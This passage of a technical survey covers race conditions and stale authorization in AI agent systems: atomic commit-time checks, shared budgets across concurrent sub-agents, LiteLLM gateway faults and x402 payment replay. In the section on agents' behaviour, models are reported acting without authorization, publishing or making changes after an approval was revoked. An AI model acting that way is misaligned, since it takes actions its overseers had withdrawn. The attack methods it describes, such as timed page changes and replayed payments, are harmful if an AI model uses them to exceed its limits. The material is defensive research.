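Lilienthal and Hong tried three defenses. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. The second defense was a monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls, which GPT-4o had identified in advance from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The descriptions alone were not enough to identify risky pairs, because the risk also depends on the user's request and the plan. The third defense fused risky pairs into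 single tools, which produced the large reduction in delay they measured in Slack.

With all three defenses, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. The fused tools did more, but they still left about 0.08 seconds in which other programs could write.

*Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers, using nine constructed pages and five real websites. While the agent was planning, the page's layout shifted, a value such as a price changed, or something such as a one-time password expired. All ten agents failed when values changed. Three resisted the layout changes because they selected page elements directly, whereas the others clicked at screen coordinates and hit whatever had moved there. Selecting an element is like using a file descriptor instead of a path name. The agent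 clicks the right button but does not detect that the price beside it has risen from $500 to $700.

The researchers added their pre-action check to one of the agents, so that the agent stopped whenever the page had changed during planning. All 14 cases produced a failure without the check, but none did in ten runs of each with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the agent's instructions had no measurable effect. The check can stop harmless actions, for example when an advertisement refreshes.

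The remaining gap was about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. The browser reports changes with a slight delay and handles the check and the click as separate commands. In a stress test, the researchers timed page changes to fall in this gap and succeeded in two of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and three of 1,000 with a random one. These rates are low for one action, but a page that many agents visit gives an attacker many attempts. They suggest a new browser function that would take an action and a condition together and perform the action only if the condition still held.

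### Why a second check only narrows the gap

Another writer can still change a permission or fact after the gate's last check, however many checks the gate adds before the call. The gap closes only if the system that executes the action checks these conditions and commits the action in one atomic step.

Databases already offer this. Suppose the gate saw version 17 of a purchase order when it approved the payment, and the database raises the version number whenever the order changes:

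```
UPDATE purchase_orders
SET    status = 'paid'
WHERE  id = 881
  AND  version = 17
```

The database tests the version and changes the status while it holds a lock on the row, so no other writer can alter the order between the two steps. If the version is now 18, the command changes nothing and the gate can treat the result as a refusal. This is a form of compare-and-swap, an update that succeeds only if the stored value is still the expected one.

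*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared separate checks with conditional writes on 16 kinds of operation in a PostgreSQL database. When a change was forced into the gap, a separate check led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of decisions, the same as no check, while conditional writes led to none. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check led to at most 0.2% unsafe writes, whereas 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe under one of these random loads. A separate check can therefore look nearly perfect in an ordinary load test and still miss every change that falls between the check and the write.

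A version condition refuses the action after any change to the row. If someone adds an audit note to a purchase order, its version rises and the payment is refused, even though it is as acceptable as before. In Zheng and colleagues' forced tests, the version condition blocked 80% of harmless changes, while a condition that named the relevant facts, such as "status is approved", blocked none. However, the named conditions did not stop any of the five hazards tested that involved facts they didn't name, including an expired approval. The version condition stopped the three that changed the row. The other two involved facts in different tables, which neither condition examined.

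When an action depends on facts in other tables, the programs that write those facts must coordinate with the agent. In one test, an agent deleted a file record while another program was adding a reference to it. The delete command checked for references and found those already saved, but in all 100 trials it missed one that the other program was still saving. Making both programs lock the file's record first prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

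The expected version must also come from the gate's own records. When Zheng and colleagues let the language model supply it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 44% of its proposals, one small model wrote a different version number from the one it had seen, and a write got through whenever that number happened to match the row's current version. No unsafe writes occurred when the check used a version recorded by the software that served the original read.

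### What a complete justification contains

A version condition on the purchase order cannot detect that Ana has withdrawn her approval, because the order itself has not changed. Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization, which appeared in July 2026 and changed substantially in a November revision, sets out what the sink has to establish. A complete justification has up to five parts, shown here for Ana's request:

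| Part | Example | Test when the effect commits |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Ana's approval of this sub-agent | It is live and covers the whole effect |
| Premises | The account record Ana relied on | Its version is still the one current when she approved |
| Dependencies | A finance review that must come first | The review is finished |
| Binding | $60, the account and the permissions | The request matches them exactly |
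| Eligibility | The parent agent's current run | Nobody has cancelled or replaced the run |

Every policy must include a grant and a binding, and specify which of the other parts apply. The facts are often spread across different services. For example, an approval service tracks whether the grant is active, while the account service tracks the current version of the record.

Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show why all the parts must belong to the same justification. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for that version, and approval 4 is later withdrawn. A sink that checks separately for a live approval and a current version accepts the change, because approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

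To prevent this, each service signs its statement together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the sink rejects statements with mismatched identifiers. In a test with LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, software without the identifier check applied a change based on two combined approvals, but refused it when the check was added. Santos-Grueiro found this failure only in constructed cases, so its frequency in practice is unknown.

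The timing of the check matters as much as its content. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, looks for a complete justification before the call but treats the result as provisional. The sink, which makes the change, repeats the search while holding its lock and commits the change in the same step. Across three test services, Santos-Grueiro ran 12 requests that should have succeeded and 12 that should have failed. Rechecking only the resource just before the call let through nine of the 12 bad requests, including all three that lost their authority after the check. CommitGate with an atomic sink blocked all 12 and accepted every good request. A sink that did the full check without CommitGate made the same decisions, so the protection came from the atomic check. CommitGate's advantage is that several services can share its logic.

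### When another service holds the permission

If approvals and accounts belong to different services, the account service cannot lock the approval record while it makes the payment. Zheng and colleagues also tested revocations that arrived after the authorization check in one system and before the write in another, and found that 9.1% of all decisions in the test led to unsafe writes.

Santos-Grueiro's design transfers a small amount of authority to the sink. The approval service checks the justification and issues a derived grant, a single-use permit that expires and covers one exact effect on one version of the resource. The sink makes the change and marks the permit as used in the same atomic step, so nobody can reuse it.

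The drawback is that the permit can remain valid after the approver revokes the original grant. If the permit lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the sink may accept it for up to τ + 2ε after issue. In one test, the permit was due to expire at tick 12 of a simulated clock. The approver revoked the grant at tick 11, but the sink accepted the permit at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. Immediate revocation requires permits that the approval service can cancel, or a commit that both services coordinate.

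A shorter lifetime reduces this exposure but causes more permits to expire unused. In tests on cloud machines with 16 workers changing separate records, about 96% of requests finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. A complete request took a median of 53 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate's own logic took less than one millisecond of that on average. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, whatever the lifetime, because its write changed the version specified in the other permits.

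### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro proved the design's main properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the model, the selection never mixes parts of different justifications, every effect has a complete justification in the state where it commits, and a derived grant works only once and only for its exact effect.

These results assume that every effect passes through the sink, that the sink checks and acts in one step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. If nobody lists the vendor block as a premise, the sink will pay a blocked vendor. The guarantee about current versions also requires honest services that never reuse an identifier and that record the version at which each approval was given. Neither prototype with separate services meets these additional conditions, so each has only the weaker guarantee for derived grants.

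The proofs apply to the model and do not show that the Python services implement it correctly. They also do not cover crashes, policy changes or how long a sink must remember used permits.

### Seventeen fixed advisories

The seventeen fixed advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected concern OpenClaw (thirteen), Cursor (two) and Claude Code (two). In five, something changed after the approval:

| What the approval covered | What changed | What the repair checks |
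|---|---|---|
| A script | Its contents | The script matches the approved copy |
| A command | The program its name led to | The name still leads to the approved program |
| A working directory | The target of a link | The directory is not a link |
| A queued action | The policy, which became stricter | The policy at delivery allows the action |
| A tool server's configuration | The command in it | A changed entry has a new approval |

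The repair for the queued action still leaves a short gap, because the action runs some time after delivery.

In the other twelve cases, the executed action differed from the approved one in its arguments, program, directory, machine or environment, or in the version of a plugin. One product let trust in one folder extend to code in another. Rechecking the original approval would not have helped, because it was still valid for something else. Santos-Grueiro classifies 13 of the 17 cases as failures of the binding, three as failures of a premise and one as a failure of the grant. Each repair checks one fact, usually at execution, which is enough to fix the reported flaw but not to show that the action is fully justified.

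### What agents do when authority changes

An agent could in principle notice a revocation and stop. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them they could make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions lapsed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking. The table shows in how many of 36 runs the agent completed the task without authorization when nothing enforced the rule. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.

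| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with notices occurred because it had sent the write together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol called it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. The sink's check is still necessary because even a model that always calls the tool can lose its authority after the last status result.

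Santos-Grueiro's July abstract reported that 262 of 270 runs reached their visible goal, but only 55 did so with authority. The November revision, however, gives these figures for Qwen alone, in a simpler test where the model saw an explicit warning and had to commit or abort. The other four models rarely ignored the warning, but they also rejected many harmless actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 54.

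Ordinary success scores can hide the problem. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, four of the models made every change after the customer's approval had been revoked, but the official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

When the sink refused a change, the stronger models mostly took a legitimate way to continue. In two coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro silently revoked permission to publish to the live system. Without a check that the permission still held, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs, with code that passed its tests. With the check, they published nothing to the live system. In 11 runs they used a test system for which they had separate approval, and in one they stopped. The instructions had named the test system as an alternative, so the result shows only that the agents could follow a fallback they were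 given.

In the 18-task study, each model had 42 runs with an enforcing sink in which it could recover, for example by reading the new version and asking again. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. The provider's filter blocked Fable's other 13 runs.

The content of a refusal message also affects whether a model retries the blocked action. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small open models tried them again. The models retried in 48% of cases when the message said only that the version had changed and came with possibly outdated data, and in 27% when it came with current data. With current data and a message that a required condition had failed, they retried in 5% of cases, and in under 2% when the message also named the condition and its present value.

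## Budgets checked by several workers at once

The gate's own approvals can make a budget check stale, since each payment leaves less for the others. Suppose Ana's parent agent has $100 left, and two workers acting for it each ask for $60 at the same moment:

```
worker A                    worker B                    stored balance
reads 100                                               100
                            reads 100                   100
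100 >= 60: approved                                     100
                            100 >= 60: approved         100
pays 60                     pays 60                     100
writes 100 - 60 = 40                                    40
                            writes 100 - 60 = 40        40
```

The workers have spent $120, but the ledger, the authoritative record of the budget, shows $40 remaining. Worker B's write overwrote worker A's, an error that database researchers call a lost update. A third worker could now get approval for another $40. If the program subtracted $60 from the stored balance instead of replacing it, the ledger would show −$20, which would reveal the overspending, but only after the money was spent.

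The possible overspend grows with the number of workers. If *n* workers all read a remaining balance of *R* before any of them records a payment, the gate may approve up to *nR* in total. Twenty workers could spend $2,000 against Ana's $100 budget.

### Why separate checks cannot protect a total

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that independent checks cannot prevent overspending. Whenever two or more agents share a budget, each can make a payment that is valid from the same starting state, even though the payments together exceed the budget. More careful checking doesn't help if each agent tracks only its own spending, because none of them can see the total.

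The proof relies on a property called invariant confluence. A rule has this property if any two changes that respect it separately also respect it when combined, and such a rule can be enforced without coordination. A spending limit has the property for refunds, since two refunds can't push spending over the limit, but not for purchases, since two purchases that each fit within the limit can exceed it together.

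Heng gives two main remedies. One is an authoritative ledger that checks the total whenever it commits a payment. The other is to divide the budget into separate quotas, so that each agent can check its own limit alone. With quotas of $50, Ana's gate would refuse both $60 requests. Agents with quotas don't have to coordinate when they pay, but one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

Heng tested both on a task from the TeamBench benchmark, in which a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, issuing 57 to 72 commands. Showing them the live count lowered the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five runs still went over. A ledger that blocked the 21st command stopped every run at 20. Quotas of 14 for the executor and six for the verifier also prevented every violation.

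A race condition probably does not explain why the teams that saw the live count exceeded the limit. If three agents each have at most one command in progress and stop when they see the limit, they can exceed it by no more than two. A median of 29 suggests that they saw the limit and continued. The result is therefore better evidence for enforcing a limit than for the claim about independent checks.

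In an earlier round, Heng's ledger made no difference because it tracked an internal tally that the task already limited, not the number of shell commands. The teams issued 22 to 67 shell commands against a limit of 20.

### The same race in online shops

Web applications had this problem long before agents did. Stender and Vidergar (2008), in *Concurrency Attacks in Web Applications*, showed how two threads using one account balance could leave the user a dollar richer. They recommended a lock or a single database transaction to prevent this. In March 2014, an attacker used thousands of simultaneous transfers to overdraw accounts at Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange. It lost all the coins it held and shut down.

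In *ACIDRain*, Warszawski and Bailis (2017) looked for such flaws in 12 popular e-commerce programs, which together ran more than two million websites. They recorded the database commands each program issued during normal use. Their tool then searched for ways in which simultaneous requests could produce a result that would be impossible if the requests ran one at a time, in any order. The researchers used their own installations to test the possible problems it flagged.

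They confirmed 22 flaws, and 11 of the 12 programs had at least one. Nine flaws corrupted stock counts, eight let customers overspend gift vouchers, and five let an order include items the customer had not paid for. The researchers had to add 200 milliseconds of network delay to reproduce eight of the flaws, so some would seldom appear in a quiet shop. But busy shops can trigger them without an attacker. One Magento user, whose shop ran on 18 front-end instances, reported a product with a stock of −14.

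The developers of Broadleaf, another of the programs, did not want a repair. They preferred to let customers use the same voucher in simultaneous checkouts, because refusing it at the last step would annoy them. A shop can reasonably accept that loss on small vouchers, but an agent's owner who sets a hard limit presumably wants any spending above it refused.

*RACEDB*, a later paper by Chen, Kwon and Lee that presents a detection tool, still describes races between requests as a significant threat to web applications that use databases.

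### Why a transaction may not help

A database transaction groups commands so that either all of them take effect or none does. Seventeen of the 22 flaws arose because the program did not put all the related steps in one transaction. Magento, for example, locked the stock record before changing it, but it checked a stock quantity that it had read before the transaction began.

The other five flaws occurred inside transactions. This code has the same weakness:

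```
begin transaction
balance = SELECT remaining FROM budgets WHERE id = 7
if balance >= 60:
    UPDATE budgets SET remaining = balance - 60 WHERE id = 7
commit
```

The isolation level, which controls how much simultaneous transactions can affect one another, determines whether two workers can safely run the budget transaction at the same time. At a common default level, Read Committed, a transaction reads only values that other transactions have committed. Both workers read the committed balance of 100. Read Committed doesn't require the balance to stay at 100 until they write, so each writes 40 and the database accepts both writes.

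A stronger level, snapshot isolation, gives each transaction a fixed view of the database. If two transactions change the same row, the database cancels one of them, which prevents this lost update. However, some ledgers store each purchase in a new row and add up the rows to find the total. Two workers then write different rows, so the database detects no conflict and both purchases can go through.

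Serializable isolation covers both cases. It requires the result to match some order in which the transactions ran one at a time. Warszawski and Bailis compared four databases at their default and strongest settings:

| Database | Isolation flaws possible by default | Still possible at the strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 5 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 5 | 0 |
| Oracle | 5 | 1 |
| SAP HANA | 5 | 1 |

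The strongest isolation level in Oracle and SAP HANA was snapshot isolation. The researchers still produced lost updates under MySQL's default level, Repeatable Read. No setting fixed the 17 flaws in which the program had grouped its commands incorrectly. According to *A Race to the Bottom* (2024), an article by the security firm Doyensec, developers usually treat the database as a black box for storage and often overlook how it handles simultaneous requests.

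### Four ways to repair the check

The smallest change to the code above is to lock the budget when reading it:

```
begin transaction
balance = SELECT remaining FROM budgets WHERE id = 7 FOR UPDATE
if balance >= 60:
    UPDATE budgets SET remaining = balance - 60 WHERE id = 7
commit
```

`FOR UPDATE` keeps other transactions from changing the row until this one finishes. Worker B waits, then reads 40 and gets a refusal. Every program that spends from the budget must use the same locking read, because an ordinary read may not wait for the lock.

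A conditional update does the check and the subtraction in one command:

```
UPDATE budgets
SET    remaining = remaining - 60
WHERE  id = 7
  AND  remaining >= 60
```

As with the version check on a purchase order, the gate refuses the payment if the command changes no rows. This works even at weak isolation levels, because the database tests the condition against the current row while it holds the lock. It also avoids the needless refusals that a version number causes. If someone else spends $10 first, the update still succeeds because the $60 payment still fits the budget. This method is the simplest of the four when one row holds the whole balance.

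Serializable isolation suits rules that involve several rows, such as a daily limit and a monthly limit:

```
repeat
    begin transaction, isolation level serializable
    read both limits and all spending that counts toward them
    if 60 does not fit under both: cancel and refuse
    record the payment of 60
until commit succeeds
```

When two workers conflict, the database may cancel one transaction. That worker must start again from the read, because repeating only the write would rely on the old check. A heavily used budget can cause many retries.

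These three repairs are enough when the gate knows the price and can record the payment immediately. A model call may take minutes, and holding a lock for that long would make every other worker wait. The fourth repair therefore uses a reservation, an amount that the ledger sets aside before the action starts:

```
UPDATE budgets SET remaining = remaining - 60       -- reserve the maximum
WHERE  id = 7 AND remaining >= 60
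if no row changed: refuse

actual = cost of the model call                     -- no lock during the call

UPDATE budgets SET remaining = remaining + (60 - actual)
WHERE  id = 7                                       -- refund the rest
```

During the call, the balance available to other workers excludes the reserved amount. If the worker crashes before the refund, the $60 stays reserved until someone finds out what happened.

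### Reserving for a price nobody knows yet

The price of a model call depends on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Software can estimate the input before the call, but the length of the answer is unknown. The gate can still calculate a maximum if the request limits the output. Let *E* be a safe estimate of the input tokens, *M* the output limit, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ the prices per input and output token. The reservation is then

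*r* = *p*ᵢ*E* + *p*ₒ*M*

Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10 per million. A request with 20,000 input tokens and a limit of 4,000 output tokens needs a reservation of 8 cents. If the answer has only 500 tokens, the call costs 4.5 cents and the ledger returns 3.5 cents.

Reserving only the typical cost would allow overspending again, even with an atomic ledger. With 9 cents left, two workers could each reserve 4.5 cents, but their answers would cost 16 cents together if both reached the output limit.

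According to *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), total spending can't exceed the budget *B* if every charge *c* is at most its reservation *r* and the ledger never lets settled charges plus open reservations exceed *B*. For the first condition to hold, the input estimate must be high enough, the provider must respect the output limit, and the price per token must stay the same. The refund must also be based on a truthful report of the charge.

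Khan simulated providers that reported too little usage. When they reported half the true amount, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the budget, by 13.9% on average. When they reported a fifth, every session exceeded it, by 138% on average. In a matching simulation at one-fifth reporting, correcting the ledger against the true bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions over budget to 593 and the average excess to about 23%. A gate that never gives refunds doesn't need the provider's report, but it leaves much of the budget unused.

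Checking the budget after each call leaves a simpler gap, since the call that crosses the limit has already cost money. Khan ran a retry loop with a budget of 2 cents under five common arrangements. Three limited the number of steps, and two tracked spending but checked it after the call. All five overspent in each of 30 runs, whereas reserving the money before the call prevented every overrun. The runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the model's random sampling. In a separate set of 160 runs, most of them with sampling on, reserving first also prevented every overrun.

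### What 63 incidents can show

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that overspent between 2023 and 2026. Khan searched the issue trackers of GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs. The search used terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and Khan kept 110 of 167 candidates from 21 projects. The 110 consisted of the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which a maintainer acknowledged a missing or faulty control, 14 requests for new budget features and five borderline cases.

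One user lost about $2,150, the largest reported loss. Another user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days to a loop that kept compressing the conversation.

Khan searched for projects and issues that mentioned cost problems, so the collection shows that such failures recur but not how common they are. It leaves out closed products, private issue trackers and reports in other languages. Khan also took a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without budget keywords, and found likely cases in 12. Only one person classified that sample, and many of its cases rest on an issue's title and first comment.

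A second reader independently classified the main collection, and the two readers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). They sorted entries into fixed bugs, open bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. The count of 63 incidents comes from a separate division that Khan made, so the high agreement does not directly support it.

Eleven of the 110 entries, from six frameworks, involved parallel delegation. In the pattern Khan reproduced from them, a parent starts several sub-agents that check one counter before any of them records its spending. Agreement on the causes was only moderate, at 0.44, because retry loops and delegation problems often overlap, so the count of 11 is rough.

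### Three children with one budget

To test this pattern, Khan gave three concurrent sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the software estimated a maximum of 31. Khan compared an unlocked counter with several protected versions, running each 30 times:

| Version | Budget | Children admitted | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
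| Python counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 |
| Rust counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without a lock, all three children passed the check before any recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units. The locked counters admitted one child, because two reservations of 31 would exceed the limit of 60. The last version spent only one unit because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt but kept the reservation at 31.

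The locked Python counter was stricter than actual usage required. Two calls would have used 46 units, and after the first child's refund, 37 units remained, enough to reserve another 31. A queue that retried refused requests could have served a second child, but in the experiment refusals were final.

Splitting 60 units three ways gave each child 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve. The program refused all three, so it stayed within the budget but did no work. At 100 units, each child had about 33 and all three finished.

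The 30 runs show how the failure happens more than how often, because sampling was off and the runs were nearly identical. The unlocked counter failed only when three calls together exceeded the budget. With a budget of 69 units or more, it would have passed the test despite having the same flaw.

### Budgets that the compiler forbids copying

The split versions use a feature of the programming language Rust. Khan represents a budget as an affine value, which a program may use at most once and cannot copy. Spending from a budget consumes the old value and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting it consumes the parent and returns two smaller budgets:

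```
(left, right) = budget.split(50, 50)
start worker_a(left)
start worker_b(right)
budget.spend(10)        -- compiler error: budget is already used up
```

The compiler rejects the last line before the program can run. Khan wrote three Rust versions of the unsafe pattern, in which children shared a budget, copied it or used it after a split. None compiled. A program may still discard a budget without spending it, which wastes money but can't cause overspending.

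The cost of a model call isn't known at compile time, so a subtraction at run time enforces the limit, just as in the locked counters. A correct lock prevents overspending equally well because it also makes the check and the reservation one atomic step. With a single agent, and so no race, a four-line Python counter with the same estimate matched the Rust version.

In Rust, a programmer can't create this race by forgetting the lock. That matters most in a large program where many people write code that spends money. But none of the 21 projects in Khan's collection uses Rust, and the protection covers only one running process, so a service that runs on several servers still needs a shared ledger. The code that creates new budgets must also be trustworthy, since the type system doesn't stop it from creating too many.

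Khan also connected the design to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and let four sub-agents draw on one pool of 5 cents. They spent 4 cents, within the limit. The pool served requests in order of arrival, and the sub-agents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A shared ledger can keep total spending within the limit and still leave one agent with very little of the budget.

### What a safe estimate costs

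Khan's default estimate used the request's length in bytes and a safety margin, and typically reserved four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates raised the average.

Large reservations limit how many calls can run at once. If calls cost $1 each but require $5 reservations, a $100 budget can support 20 simultaneous calls instead of 100. Refunding the unused part of each reservation allows more calls later, but the last few dollars may be too little for another reservation. In a single-agent test with Rig, the gate served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a fifth of the budget unspent.

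Holding reserved money can also be expensive if the owner pays in advance. Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents would tie up $3,000 a day. If the provider bills afterward, a reservation is only a ledger entry.

Better estimates reduce the waste. An estimate that adapted to earlier calls lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the cost. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, brought the reservation close to the exact cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. This delay doesn't create a race as long as the program counts the tokens before it makes the atomic reservation.

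The estimate can be too low for reasoning models, which write hidden text before they answer. Khan found that providers billed for hidden tokens that the ordinary output limit did not cover, which could amount to five to 50 times the visible answer. The true charge could then exceed the reservation even with a lock in place.

If a provider's output limit already includes hidden reasoning tokens, the ordinary formula works. If the provider limits reasoning separately, Khan recommends setting that limit first, then adding it to the reservation. Including hidden tokens makes reservations even larger. For models with extended reasoning, Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

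### Spending limits in model gateways

Companies often enforce these budgets in a model gateway, a service that forwards requests to model providers and tracks their cost. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, has had several faults of the kinds described above.

When several copies of the gateway run at once, they need to keep a consistent spending total. According to *Budget Routing*, LiteLLM's guide to its provider budgets, such installations synchronize spending through Redis, a shared data store. In an older version of LiteLLM's code, each copy kept a total in memory and synchronized it every five seconds. If ten copies each spent $1 per second, each could therefore miss up to $45 of the others' spending. Synchronizing more often would reduce the error, but only an atomic reservation in the shared store would remove it.

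The check itself can also be faulty. The unsigned article *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* says LiteLLM read its budget counters, changed them and wrote them back without synchronization, as the two workers did with Ana's balance. The gateway's count of provider failures had the same flaw, so it stayed too low under concurrent load and the gateway kept sending requests to providers that were down. In February 2026, LiteLLM's developers merged an atomic check for a requests-per-minute limit, then reverted it.

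Resetting a budget can also interfere with the check. LiteLLM runs a scheduled job that starts each new budget period. In some releases, the job set the spending counter to zero too early. According to LiteLLM's release notes, this briefly allowed requests to bypass the budget each time the job ran. With the fix, the job changes the counter only when a new period begins.

A gateway also can't enforce a budget if it has no spending total to check. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway reads spending from its database. If an operator sets a global budget without connecting a database, the gateway logs a warning at startup but lets requests continue past the limit.

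Some gateways now reserve money before the call. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement*, the documentation for an experimental gateway, describes reserving the estimated cost atomically and then correcting it. LiteLLM also reserves money, but near the limit it has allowed a request to run with less than its maximum cost reserved. With 2 cents left, LiteLLM might reserve only 2 cents for a request that could cost 8, allowing it to overspend by 6.

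The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* describe a stricter setting that refuses such a request. It calculates the maximum from the input and the output limit, or assumes about 16,000 tokens if the request sets no limit. Gateways keep the old behavior unless operators turn the setting on.

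## Payments that settle after they are approved

A gate can reserve money atomically if its own ledger controls that money. Once a payment leaves the ledger, several organizations handle it. One checks that the buyer can pay, another sends the payment, and a third makes it final seconds or days later. The buyer's balance can change at any point before then, and if the payment fails, the seller may already have delivered.

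### Card holds and balance checks

Card payments deal with this problem by splitting a purchase into authorization and capture. At a fuel pump, the station first asks the driver's bank to authorize a maximum, say $100. The bank places a hold on that amount, which reduces what the driver can spend elsewhere but moves no money. Once the tank is full, the station captures the actual price, perhaps $60, and the bank releases the other $40. If the station never captures the payment, the hold eventually expires.

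A hold reserves the payment amount in the bank's ledger, and it works because the same bank approves every other purchase on the card. The payment can still be reversed after the capture if the cardholder disputes the charge.

A balance check doesn't reserve any money. Two sellers can both find $100 in an account and each deliver $60 worth of goods, just as two workers can both pass an unlocked budget check. If the account can't go below zero, however, one of the sellers goes unpaid and bears the loss.

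### How an agent pays with x402

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web request as part of the request itself. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced it in May 2025 and named it after a long-unused web status code, 402 Payment Required. Most payments use USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar, and settle on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, put the total at about 130 million transactions by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since late 2025.

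Suppose Ana's agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent:

1. The agent requests the forecast. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a quote that gives the price, the token and the recipient.
2. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signature attached.
3. The seller verifies the signature and checks that the wallet holds enough money. Most sellers leave this to a facilitator, a service that also submits payments to the blockchain.
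4. The seller does the work.
5. The facilitator submits the payment and waits for the blockchain to confirm it.
6. The seller returns the forecast.

This is the order in x402's *Facilitator*, part of the protocol's official documentation. The third step checks the agent's balance but doesn't hold the money, so the agent can spend it elsewhere while the seller works. Some sellers also deliver before the fifth step, because waiting for a blockchain slows down a request that would otherwise take milliseconds.

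In a worked example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, from September 2026, the wallet's signature covers the payer, the payee, the amount, the validity period and a nonce. The token's contract, the blockchain program that keeps its balances, accepts each nonce only once. The web address of the purchased item travels with the payment, but the signature does not cover it.

### One payment, several deliveries

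Ling and colleagues drew five conditions from the protocol's specification, earlier research and vendors' documentation, and then tested whether real software met them:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller |
| Value consistency | The payment covers the agreed price |
| Context binding | An authorization pays only for the item the buyer chose |
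| Authorization uniqueness | One authorization buys at most one delivery |
| Execution conservation | Costly work starts only once the payment is confirmed or the money is locked |

To test authorization uniqueness, the researchers connected their own shop to Coinbase's facilitator and, in each of 50 rounds, sent it 20 simultaneous requests carrying the same signed payment. In three rounds (6%), the shop delivered twice, with different content each time, while the blockchain recorded one payment. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

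The token's contract worked correctly in these rounds, accepting the nonce once and rejecting the second attempt. But the shop had already answered both requests, because both passed verification before the blockchain marked the nonce as used. The seller bears the loss and can't find it on the blockchain, which shows one valid payment and doesn't record the second delivery.

A seller that keeps no record of used payments can lose far more. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a service on a public test network, where the tokens have no value. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times and received one payment of a tenth of a cent. The researchers' own test shop kept no record of used payments and delivered for every copy.

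Context binding fails because the signature omits the item, so a payment for one item also fits any other item that the same seller offers at the same price. Ling and colleagues tried this substitution 100 times and succeeded every time. None of the four official software kits they examined had a sound check. The Java kit compared the item's address with the request, but it read the address from the unsigned part of the message. The seller still receives the right amount, so the harm depends on other differences between the two items, such as a stock limit or an access restriction. Of 868 web hosts in Coinbase's registry, 331 offered several items at the same price.

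### An allowance that fifty requests all passed

A fixed price does not suit model calls because their cost is unknown in advance. In x402's `upto` scheme, the buyer signs a maximum and the seller charges the actual amount afterward. This resembles paying at a fuel pump, except that nobody places a hold on the buyer's funds.

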